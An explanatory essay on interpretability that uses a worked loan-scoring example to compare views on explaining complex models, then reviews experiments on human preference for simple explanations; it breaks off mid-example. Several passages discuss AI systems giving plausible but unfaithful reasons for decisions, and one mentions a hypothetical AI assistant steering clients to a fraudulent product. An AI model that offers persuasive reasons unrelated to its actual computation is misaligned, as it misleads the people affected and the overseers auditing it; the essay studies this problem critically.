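# Human preference for simple explanations and the limits of understanding complex models

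## What it means to follow a model and to explain one of its decisions

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It turns facts, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as approval or refusal. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models like this for decisions about people, and those people often want to know the reason for a decision, usually in a short answer. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper on how an inspection company might certify machine-learning products, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) observe that people like simple explanations for decisions and are often willing to give simple arguments for their own. A large model may perform millions of calculations to produce one output, so a short answer has to leave out nearly all of them.

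The *simplicity preference* is the tendency to favour the explanation with fewer causes, or the model that is less flexible in fitting the data. Whether it leads people towards the truth is an empirical question. Some terms need defining first, because writers on machine learning use a few of the central ones in incompatible ways.

### A loan decision worked by hand

Suppose a lender scores each applicant with this formula:

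score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in job

Income is in units of 10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant who earns 40,000, has missed two payments and has spent one year in the job scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan. With only one missed payment, the score would be 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, and the lender would approve the loan.

The numbers 2, −3 and 1 and the cut-off of 5 are the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it treats an input. Different values would give a different model of the same form. All the models of that form make up a *model class*, the family of functions from which training picks one. Linear formulas like the lender's are one class, and neural networks with a given layout are another.

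Training needs a record of past cases. Each past borrower i comes with some facts xᵢ and a known outcome zᵢ, say whether the borrower repaid. Winter and colleagues write the model as f(x, Φ), where Φ stands for all the parameters at once, and training as a search for the Φ that makes the total

Σ loss( f(xᵢ, Φ), zᵢ )

as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the recorded outcome. So nobody at the lender need ever have decided that a missed payment should cost three points. The −3 is whatever fitted the record best, given the other parameters.

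The *operation count* is the number of elementary calculations a model performs to turn one input into one output. For the formula it is six: three multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and the comparison with 5. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed the count in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* as a measure of how much work a person must do to run a model by hand. Their version also includes the steps in which a computer fetches a number or checks whether it has reached the end of a branch. In their example of a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, an input that reached its answer after five questions took 17 operations, and one that needed ten questions took 32. The count can therefore vary from one applicant to the next under the same model.

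Suppose the lender now replaces the formula with 500 decision trees. Each tree has at most ten questions (is income above 35,000? is there more than one missed payment?) and ends in "approve" or "refuse", and the lender goes with the majority. One application now takes up to 5,000 comparisons, or 16,000 operations for the trees alone if counted as Slack and colleagues do. This size is ordinary for such a model. Developers who want trees to match the accuracy of other methods typically combine hundreds or thousands of them, according to KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*.

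Suppose the 500 trees also refuse the applicant above, but approve the same application with one fewer missed payment. Anyone who can run the model twice can confirm this. The sentence "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" is then as true as it was under the formula, even though nobody can hold all the trees in mind.

### Two uses of "white box"

Winter and colleagues hold that every trained model is a *white box*, a system whose every internal state and calculation someone can inspect, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. This includes the 500 trees, which many people would call a *black box*, a system that people can study only through its inputs and outputs. Their reason is that a model combines basic mathematical operations, and an engineer can trace each of these down to the last bit and repeat it with the same result. To be sure how a black box behaves,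 an examiner would have to try every possible input, and just twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant allow more than a million combinations. Winter and colleagues grant that even when people can inspect every step, the complexity of the model class and the number of operations can make it impossible for a human to grasp the process as a whole.

People who audit AI systems also commonly use the words this way, to describe what someone can access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the terms from security and software testing. An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs and look at outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the parameters and the intermediate calculations. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on who is examining it. Winter and colleagues accept that a machine-learning service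 is a black box to its customers, because the provider keeps the internals private. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the underlying model can examine its parameters and training data. The firm that deployed it has logs and settings, which they call grey-box access, and an outside regulator has only the inputs and outputs.

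Other writers classify models by how easily a person can read them. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, describe white-box models as those whose structure lets a human observer understand the logic behind a decision. Their examples include decision trees and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the lender's into a probability. Their black-box models include neural networks and random forests (collections of trees much like the lender's 500). Writers also disagree about which models to call "glass boxes". Winter and colleagues say the term would be a more accurate name for deep neural networks, since one can look inside and see what each component is doing, while *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves "glass-box" for models whose decision process developers and experts can directly understand. Two people can therefore agree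 on every fact about the 500 trees and still disagree about whether they are a black box.

It is clearer to use "white box" only for access to a model's workings, and to call a model that is small and plain enough for a person to follow a *readable model*. The lender's formula is both, while the 500 trees are a white box to the lender but are not readable. A model's class does not determine whether it is readable. Hong and colleagues note that trees with many branches and linear formulas with many terms become hard to follow too, and Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

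A full listing of a model's contents does little to make the model understandable. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students of the subject understand those lines well enough. Training then produces millions of parameters, which together with the elementary operations describe the network completely but are far harder to understand than the code. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) goes further and argues that a complete list of a network's matrices should not, in general, count as an informative description of its algorithm, because an algorithm ought to be succinct and intelligible.

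### Following one case and grasping the whole

*Whole-model understanding* is a grasp of how a model treats all its inputs. A reader can gain this for the formula in a minute or two. Each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by three points, as much as 15,000 of income raises it. So any refused applicant who scored at least 2 and has a missed payment on record would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. No general statement like this is possible for the 500 trees, because the effect of a missed payment depends on which branch the applicant's other details lead to in each tree. Removing one missed payment might change the result in eighty trees for one applicant and in none for another.

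*Simulatability* is a person's ability to work through a model on a given input and reach its output. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to verify a model's calculation of a client's risk score. Some definitions are stricter. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and also calculate the output, so its definition includes much of what it means to understand the whole model.

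Lipton noted that these can differ, since the size of a tree may grow much faster than the path any one input takes through it. In the lender's model, a full tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions, and an applicant meets ten of them. The 500 trees together contain more than half a million questions, and one application uses less than one per cent of them. At five seconds per comparison, a clerk could work through the application in about seven hours. The clerk would then know what the model does with this applicant without having seen the other 99 per cent of its questions.

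Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in "reasonable" time. He concedes that the word is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that the disagreement might span only a few orders of magnitude. Seven hours of working through a model by hand seems too long for a loan decision but might be acceptable in a criminal trial. That estimate also assumes the person makes no mistakes, and Slack and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

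A *decision explanation* is an account of why a model gave one particular output. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) also uses a refused loan to separate "local" accounts, which concern one person's rejection, from "global" ones, which concern what matters for getting a loan in general. The sentence about the missed payment is a modest local account. It gives the applicant one change that would have reversed the outcome, but leaves out how the trees arrived at it. Someone chose to cite the missed payment, though other changes would have served as well. Under the formula, either another 10,000 of income or two more years in the job would have raised the score to 5.

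How far a person can understand a decision without understanding the model is disputed. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that the two are levels of the same kind of understanding, and that explaining a single decision requires at least a simplified, approximate model of the system behind it, not just knowledge of what the system does. This requirement seems too demanding for a loan applicant who mainly wants to know what to change before applying again, but about right for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender treats similar people alike, because true statements about individual applicants, however many, can't answer that question.

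### What caused a decision and what persuades people to accept it

Suppose the lender adds a second program to write refusal letters. It learned from letters that loan officers wrote in earlier years, and it receives the application and the outcome but none of the trees' calculations. Its letter gives the applicant's short time in the job as the reason for the refusal. This is an *after-the-fact explanation*, one produced after the decision by a different process from the one that made it. Such an explanation can be correct, but this one is based on how loan officers used to write, and it would sound just as plausible if time in the job had made no difference to the trees' decision. Lipton describes a real system like this, in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, described a strategy in words. Lipton warns that these descriptions, however plausible,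 might not give the real basis of the actions.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

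Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it matches how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge the match would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Usefulness cannot establish the match either, as their example of a fictional system shows. The system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

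The lender can roughly check the reason given in the refusal letter by changing the application to show ten years in the job and running the trees again. If the result is still a refusal, changing the time in the job would not have altered the outcome by itself. If the result is an approval, time in the job could have made a difference, but it was not necessarily the main reason. Faithfulness comes in degrees partly because of this, and partly because any short account omits something. Demichelis compares explanations to maps, which are useful only if they contain less than the territory. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure instead whether an interpretation is faithful enough for its purpose.

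People also explain their decisions after the fact. Lipton remarks that the processes by which humans make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them. *Confabulation* is sincerely explaining one's choice by a reason that did not produce it. A loan officer who knowingly hides a prejudice behind talk of job tenure is lying, while one who wrongly believes that job tenure was the reason is confabulating, though both might send the applicant the same letter.

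Winter and colleagues treat making a decision and finding arguments that get people to accept it as separate problems. A lender could write a letter that persuades an applicant to accept a refusal without explaining what caused it. Even if the lender published all 500 trees, with every question and threshold, and the applicant could check any step, nobody could say how the model treats borrowers in general. It remains unclear what people should ask of a model that they can inspect completely but cannot follow.

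## Four views of what to ask of a model too complex to follow

Nobody can grasp the lender's 500 trees as a whole, and writers on machine learning disagree about what to ask of such a model. Some would ask only for evidence that it works. Others would keep it out of important decisions whenever a readable model does as well. A third group thinks the lender owes the applicant an explanation of the decision, and can give one without explaining the model. A fourth group hopes to make large models understandable by studying them piece by piece.

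### Test the model and do not demand reasons

Winter and colleagues were answering people who want to allow machine learning only if the system gives convincing arguments for its decisions. Their reply goes roughly as follows:

1. A trained model is a white box, but it can still be too complex for a person to understand as a whole.
2. People's own decisions are no easier to explain. Most of them draw on a lifetime of experience and thousands of pieces of information, and the simple reasons that people give afterwards are justifications or teaching aids, not causes.
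3. An argument that convinces people need not be true, and history offers plenty that were false.
4. A system that has to supply convincing arguments may therefore supply false ones. Requiring them is a mistake until someone can ensure that an explanation correctly represents what caused the decision.

Winter and colleagues object to requiring explanations only while nobody can tell the faithful ones from the persuasive ones. They do not object to explanations that report real causes, and they call extracting knowledge from trained models promising. Their argument also depends less on the comparison with people than it seems to. If people turned out to know their own reasons quite well, a machine's persuasive arguments could still be false. Winter and colleagues would lose only the reply that their opponents hold machines to a standard that people fail to meet.

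They propose checking the data and the training method that produced the model, then measuring its results on cases not used in training. Suppose the lender keeps 2,000 past borrowers out of the training data and finds that the 500 trees misjudge 160 of them, or 8 per cent. If future applicants are like these borrowers, a standard calculation puts the long-run error rate between about 6.8 and 9.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation uses only the number of cases and the number of errors, so it is the same for a formula with six operations as for a model with a billion. This makes testing attractive for models that nobody can follow.

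That condition matters because the lender has repayment records only for people it approved, and they may not resemble the people who now apply. Winter and colleagues require test data that represent the task, and they assume that the process generating the data stays stable once the model is in use. They concede that this assumption may fail in high-risk applications such as automated driving, where developers collect data in one region and deploy the model in another.

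Their audit catalogue contains about 200 requirements, in chapters on secure software development, on functional requirements such as data and model selection, and on ethics and data protection. Auditors read the documentation, interview the people responsible and inspect test records. A certificate lasts three years, with a check every year, and a changed model needs a follow-up audit. How strict the audit is depends on the worst harm that the application could do:

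| Criticality level | Examples of possible harm | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No harm to living beings, no ethical or privacy concerns | Basic competent development |
| 2 | Limited, non-permanent harm; ethical violations without identifiable harm to actual people | Industry standards and current best practice |
| 3 | Death or lifelong restriction; severe financial consequences from manipulated data | Safety and security measures beyond best practice |
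| 4 | Many deaths; permanent damage to the environment | The same, with every component formally secured and validated |

Winter and colleagues ask for interpretability only at levels 3 and 4, and only "to some degree" and without any loss of performance. In 2021 the catalogue went no higher than level 2, so a product could get a certificate without being interpretable. The right level for the lender's model isn't obvious, but it seems to be above 2, and so outside what the catalogue could certify, because wrongly refusing people does them identifiable harm.

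Someone who understood a model perfectly would still miss some of the mistakes that the auditors look for. In one case, the fault was in how researchers handled the data. They were predicting premature births from recordings, and because such births were rare, they added extra copies of those cases before dividing the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same case ended up in both sets, and the models looked nearly perfect. Testing can also mislead if the measure is wrong. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a model that declares everyone healthy is 99 per cent accurate. In a contest to recognise marine animals by sound, one team reached almost 100 per cent by using the lengths, time stamps and order of the audio files. Winter and colleagues accept that interpretability methods might catch obvious cases of this kind, so even on their view, looking inside the model can help.

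They also warn that requiring a system's decisions to look sensible can make it perform worse. A program that plays the board game Go may win with a move that looks silly to every human player, and a rule against such moves would make it lose more games. The example concerns systems that learn by trial and error, which the catalogue does not cover, but the same worry applies to any model constrained to act in ways people find reasonable.

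In *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, the philosopher Juan Durán tries to explain why good evidence of this sort is enough for belief. He begins with Paul Humphreys's notion of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements. Humphreys attributed this opacity to the speed of computers. A person could in principle examine every step of a calculation if it were slowed down enough, but nobody can wait that long, so Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. But speed can't be the whole problem, because the clerk who spent seven hours on one application saw every step that mattered for it and still did not understand the model.

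Durán proposes *computational reliabilism* as an alternative to transparency. Durán and Formanek first developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It holds that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that an algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán compares this with trust in a microscope, which is justified because the makers used the laws of optics, the observers have the right training, and other scientists can reject a bad observation. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about doctors in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners even though they can't fully explain how the scanners work.

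Durán argues that an algorithm needs more than accuracy to be reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. When they shuffled the labels at random, performance fell to the level of guessing, so the network had learned some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the relevant sciences connects it to the shape of a mouth. He therefore counts expert knowledge, fit with established science and open criticism as evidence of reliability, along with technical performance. This standard is more demanding than a good test score but also vaguer, and Durán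 admits that he has no complete answer to how to weigh these indicators when they conflict.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. If a second program reports how the first one works, people need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. But they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust does not require it. They add that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its prediction but does not determine how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors can both accept the prediction, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

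### Use only models that people can follow where the stakes are high

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals can mostly avoid this problem by using readable models. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. By this definition, the 500 trees are a black box even to the lender.

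Rudin's best-known argument is about explaining a model with a second, simpler one. Suppose the lender fits one small tree to the outputs of the 500. If the small tree agreed with the 500 on every possible application, the lender could use it instead of them. Wherever it disagrees, it describes the model wrongly, so a small tree that agrees on 90 per cent of applications is wrong about the model on the other 10 per cent.

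Even when the simple model and the complex one agree on a particular applicant, they may reach that answer in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

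This argument seems right about any explanation that stands in for the whole model. It has much less force against "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan", which is true of the 500 trees and doesn't replace them. Rudin has other reasons for thinking that statements like this are not enough. A judge or a loan officer often knows something that is not in the database and has to combine it with the score. The COMPAS score doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it at once in a readable model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If people mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

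The proposal depends heavily on Rudin's claim that readable models are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, as in a loan application. Rudin also reports never having found a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box. Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods are. Rudin concedes that readable models take more work and expertise to build, and that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

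Some people want more than readability. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that for many important decisions, AI systems should reason as their users do, or would with enough time and information, and report that reasoning faithfully. The lender's formula might fail this standard. When researchers interviewed people about such decisions, many described rules with thresholds, such as "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments", which a weighted sum does not capture.

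Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States and found some demand for AI that reasons like a person. They described three imaginary systems and told participants to assume that all were equally accurate. The first could not explain how it reached its output, the second accurately reported reasoning that could feel foreign, and the third accurately reported reasoning designed to mirror that of "a thoughtful, informed person". About 87 per cent could imagine some situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. A statistically significant majority chose it for five of 16 specific uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. For autonomous vehicles and kidney allocation, more than a quarter called it "essential" that the AI decide as they themselves would with enough time and information.

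The 87 per cent overstates people's enthusiasm, since it is easy to imagine one such situation, and 11 of the 16 uses had no clear majority. The wording probably raised support too, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. Keswani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It held accuracy fixed, so it shows that some people care how a system reasons even when this doesn't affect how often the system is right, but it can't show how much accuracy they would give up.

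### Explain the decision and leave the model alone

Rudin's argument treats an explanation as a copy of the model, so an explanation that leaves things out is a bad one. Tim Miller starts instead from how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

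Explanations are *contrastive* because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the *foil*. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and the user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Miller's table of features lists three other differences, in the number of eyes, the type of eyes and the presence of wings, but the answer is good without them. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same survey, points out that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer needs to understand only the difference between two cases and not every cause of the event.

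In the loan case, the explanation depends on the foil. Under the original formula, the applicant scores 3 after one year in the job. A neighbour with the same income and the same two missed payments has spent five years in the job, scores 8 − 6 + 5 = 7 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks "why me and not my neighbour?", the answer is the time in the job, since nothing else differs. If the applicant asks why the lender approved a loan last year, before the second missed payment, but not this time, the answer may be that payment. Both answers are short and true, so a lender that gives only one reason is guessing which question the applicant had in mind.

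Explanations are *selected* because people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. The causes of a ball's bouncing go back to the Big Bang, but an adult can tell a child why it stops without tracing them all. Explanations are *social* because the explainer chooses what to say according to what the listener seems to know. On this account, a short explanation isn't a degraded version of a full one, so it can be acceptable to give one reason for a model's decision even though the model performs millions of operations. Miller admits, however, that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, and an accurate explanation can still mislead by what it leaves out.

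Hind, Wei and colleagues at IBM Research (2019) propose, in *TED*, a way to produce short reasons without examining the model's internal workings. They compare it to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor gives the right decision for each example application and the reason for it. The training data contain "refuse, insufficient salary" and "refuse, too much existing debt" as separate answers, and the model learns to predict the decision and the reason together. Customers get reasons in words they understand, and the owner keeps its methods private. But Hind and colleagues count a reason as accurate if it matches the one an expert supplied. A model could predict the expert's reason every time and still have reached the decision in a different way, much like the refusal letters that the lender's second program wrote.

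European law requires something close to an explanation of the individual decision. After an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked for it. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that she had a right to an explanation that enabled her to understand and challenge the decision (court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

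The company has to explain the procedure and principles but does not have to disclose the algorithm. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*, a court can examine the matter in private if trade secrets are at stake. The court also held that handing over an algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and suggested that a company might tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. So publishing all 500 trees would probably not satisfy the law, while the sentence about the missed payment might largely satisfy it. Rudin had complained that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. The judgment refers to the principles "actually applied", which at least seems to rule out a plausible story unrelated to the calculation.

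Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people significantly harmed by decisions that organisations make using high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as passed in 2024 set the article to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements but covers only high-risk systems, so a postponement could make it unclear when people can use this right.

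### Take the model apart until its pieces make sense

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, question the assumption behind all of these positions that a large model will stay incomprehensible as a whole. They often compare their work to reverse-engineering a computer program. The machine code is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, but a patient engineer can recover the routines it was built from.

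Chris Olah and colleagues set out the premises in the 2020 essay *Zoom In*. A network contains *features*, internal quantities that respond to something a person can name. The connections between features form *circuits*, which carry out small calculations that a person can understand. Similar features and circuits turn up in different networks, so what researchers learn from one will help with the next. In a common example given by Winter and colleagues, the early layers of an image network typically respond to edges and corners, and later layers to things like a dog's eye or a car's wheel.

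If these premises hold, the operation count overstates how hard a network is to understand. Suppose one part of an image network detects vertical edges by multiplying each 3-by-3 patch of pixels by the same nine numbers. For a 200-by-200-pixel picture, this takes about 360,000 multiplications, but "it detects vertical edges everywhere" describes all of them. To understand the network, a person would have to learn what its parts do and how they fit together, but might never need to follow the individual calculations.

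Meaningful parts are not enough. Every question in the lender's 500 trees makes sense ("is income above 35,000?"), but nobody understands the whole. The programme therefore also needs the parts to combine in ways that people can describe briefly, and it needs a way to test those descriptions. The usual test is to alter a part and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the description predicts. If the programme succeeded, it would provide a method for making sure that an explanation represents the real causes, which Winter and colleagues say is missing. It would also remove much of Rudin's objection to large models, since people could then follow them.

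### What each view needs to be true

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who believes that a refused applicant has a right to a reason won't give it up because the model did well in tests. But a good deal of it turns on matters of fact:

- Do simple explanations tend to be true? If people prefer them for some other reason, an applicant's satisfaction with a short answer is no evidence that the answer is right.
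- Do people know the real reasons for their own decisions? Winter and colleagues assume that they mostly don't. If they do, it is more reasonable to expect reasons from a machine that takes over a loan officer's job.
- How large can a model get before people can no longer follow it? Rudin's rule would achieve little if people already lose their way in models of the size that lenders need.
- How much accuracy do readable models give up? If the answer is "none", it is hard to defend using anything else for bail or credit. If it is "a lot" for some tasks, a ban would mean more wrong decisions about real people.
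- Can a short reason for one decision be true to the model that made it, and can anyone check? Miller's approach and European law both need this, and Winter and colleagues doubted in 2021 that anyone could yet ensure it. The question is especially pressing for language models, which readily give reasons in fluent prose.
- Do large networks come apart into pieces that people can understand, and do the pieces account for most of what the network does? A few well-understood circuits in a network with billions of parameters would be interesting science, but would not tell a regulator how the network treats people.

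## Why people prefer simple explanations and when the preference misleads them

Psychologists have mostly studied the preference for simple explanations by asking people to choose between one cause and several. In an early experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993), people read about a woman called Cheryl who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They thought pregnancy was a better explanation than the combination of mononucleosis, a stop to exercising and a virus.

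It is hard to tell from this whether the participants cared about simplicity, because they may just have been choosing the most likely explanation. Pregnancy may be more likely than three separate problems at once, and *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) notes that the participants themselves judged it more likely.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases that nobody could have an opinion about. Each participant played a doctor on the planet Zorg, whose patient Treda had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always caused both symptoms. Morad's disease caused only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection caused only the spots. Either Tritchet's syndrome alone or the other two diseases together would therefore explain both symptoms. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96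 per cent of participants chose the single disease.

Choosing Tritchet's was not unreasonable, because if all three diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two. Of the people who chose it, 39 per cent gave this reason, another 39 per cent said that one disease was enough to explain both symptoms, and 17 per cent appealed to simplicity itself.

In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If aliens catch these diseases independently, about 504 of them have both Morad's and Humel, ten times as many as have Tritchet's. Seven of the 18 students who saw these figures still found Tritchet's the more satisfying explanation.

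The figures did influence people. The share choosing one disease was 94 per cent when it was 15 times as likely as the pair, 67 per cent when it was half as likely, and 39 per cent when it was a tenth as likely. Lombrozo calculated that the group behaved roughly like someone who takes proper account of the figures but starts by believing that one disease is four times as likely as two (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). If the figures make two diseases twice as likely as one, such a person still considers one disease twice as likely as two. They consider the explanations equally likely only when the figures make two diseases about four times as likely as one.

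Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason students chose the single disease. About 69 per cent of them solved a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases. They apparently didn't think to do the calculation for Treda. In a later experiment, Lombrozo did the calculation for students and told them that about 73 aliens had both Morad's and Humel, while 50 had Tritchet's. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of students who saw equivalent figures without the number for the pair. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference, and 46 per cent still chose one disease.

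People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they don't know. Someone who receives an explanation of a decision usually doesn't know these probabilities. For example, a rejected loan applicant doesn't know how often a missed payment alone leads to a refusal, or how often it takes both a missed payment and a low income.

The preference can also affect what people remember. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 participants learned how common the diseases were from slides of aliens shown for two seconds each. Only 5 of 75 aliens, or about 7 per cent, tested positive for the disease that caused both symptoms. Participants then explained Treda's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, participants who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who chose two diseases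 estimated it at 8 per cent. When two diseases were ten times as likely, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent. The second difference wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the two combined were. The participants who chose the single disease didn't make this error about the other diseases.

This could mean that some people chose the single disease because they misremembered the slides. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo varied whether participants explained the symptoms before or after estimating the frequencies, and concluded that committing to a simple but unlikely explanation distorts memory. That would be a serious problem for anyone checking an explanation against experience. A loan officer who accepts that short job tenure explains most refusals might later remember more refused applicants with short tenure than there were.

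Explaining may itself strengthen the preference, though the evidence is thin. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, Walker and colleagues found that five-year-olds who were asked why some plants were sick had a stronger bias towards the simple answer than those who weren't asked. They did not find this in four- or six-year-olds.

### People count the causes that remain unexplained

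"Simple" could mean several things. Lombrozo counted the causes in an explanation, but Pacer and Lombrozo later argued that people count only what they call *root* causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained.

In one example, Billy suffers from fatigue and weight loss. Insomnia would explain the fatigue, and a loss of appetite would explain the weight loss. Billy may have developed these two problems separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation with depression has three causes, and the one without it has two. But the longer explanation leaves only depression unexplained, while the shorter one leaves both insomnia and loss of appetite unexplained. Someone who counts every cause should therefore prefer the shorter explanation, and someone who counts only root causes should prefer the longer one.

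Pacer and Lombrozo tested choices like this in four experiments with invented alien diseases, and people preferred the explanation with fewer root causes. Evidence that the other explanation was more probable weakened the preference but did not remove it. The preference was stronger when the root cause was strongly linked to its effects.

Counting this way is reasonable because it can favour the more likely explanation. Suppose that 5 per cent of people have depression and that it always causes both insomnia and loss of appetite. Among everyone else, 10 per cent have insomnia and 10 per cent have a poor appetite, independently of each other. Then about 5 per cent of people have both problems because of depression and slightly under 1 per cent have both by coincidence, so the longer explanation, depression, is about five times as likely. In *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment*, Brooke-Wilson,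 Rosenfeld and colleagues modelled key results from Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments and concluded that probability alone could account for this form of the preference.

A simple explanation therefore need not be short, and people may be drawn to causes that played no part in a model's calculation. If the refused applicant fell ill last year, earned less as a result and missed two payments, "I was ill" explains both facts on the application. By this count, it is a simpler explanation of the refusal than "my income was low and I had missed two payments". Illness may well explain how the applicant got into difficulty, but the lender's model has no information about it and would have refused a healthy applicant with the same record.

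### The clock with two faults

Preferring one cause to two is often good reasoning, and we can work out when it isn't. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe a museum's collection of old clocks, one of which runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems. Worn gears always make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction always makes it skip hours. Nothing else causes either problem, and the three faults occur independently.

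Suppose first that each fault is rare, occurring in 20 per cent of the clocks. Then 20 per cent have misplaced spring-plugs, while only 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent, have both worn gears and a winding malfunction, so the single fault is five times as common as the pair.

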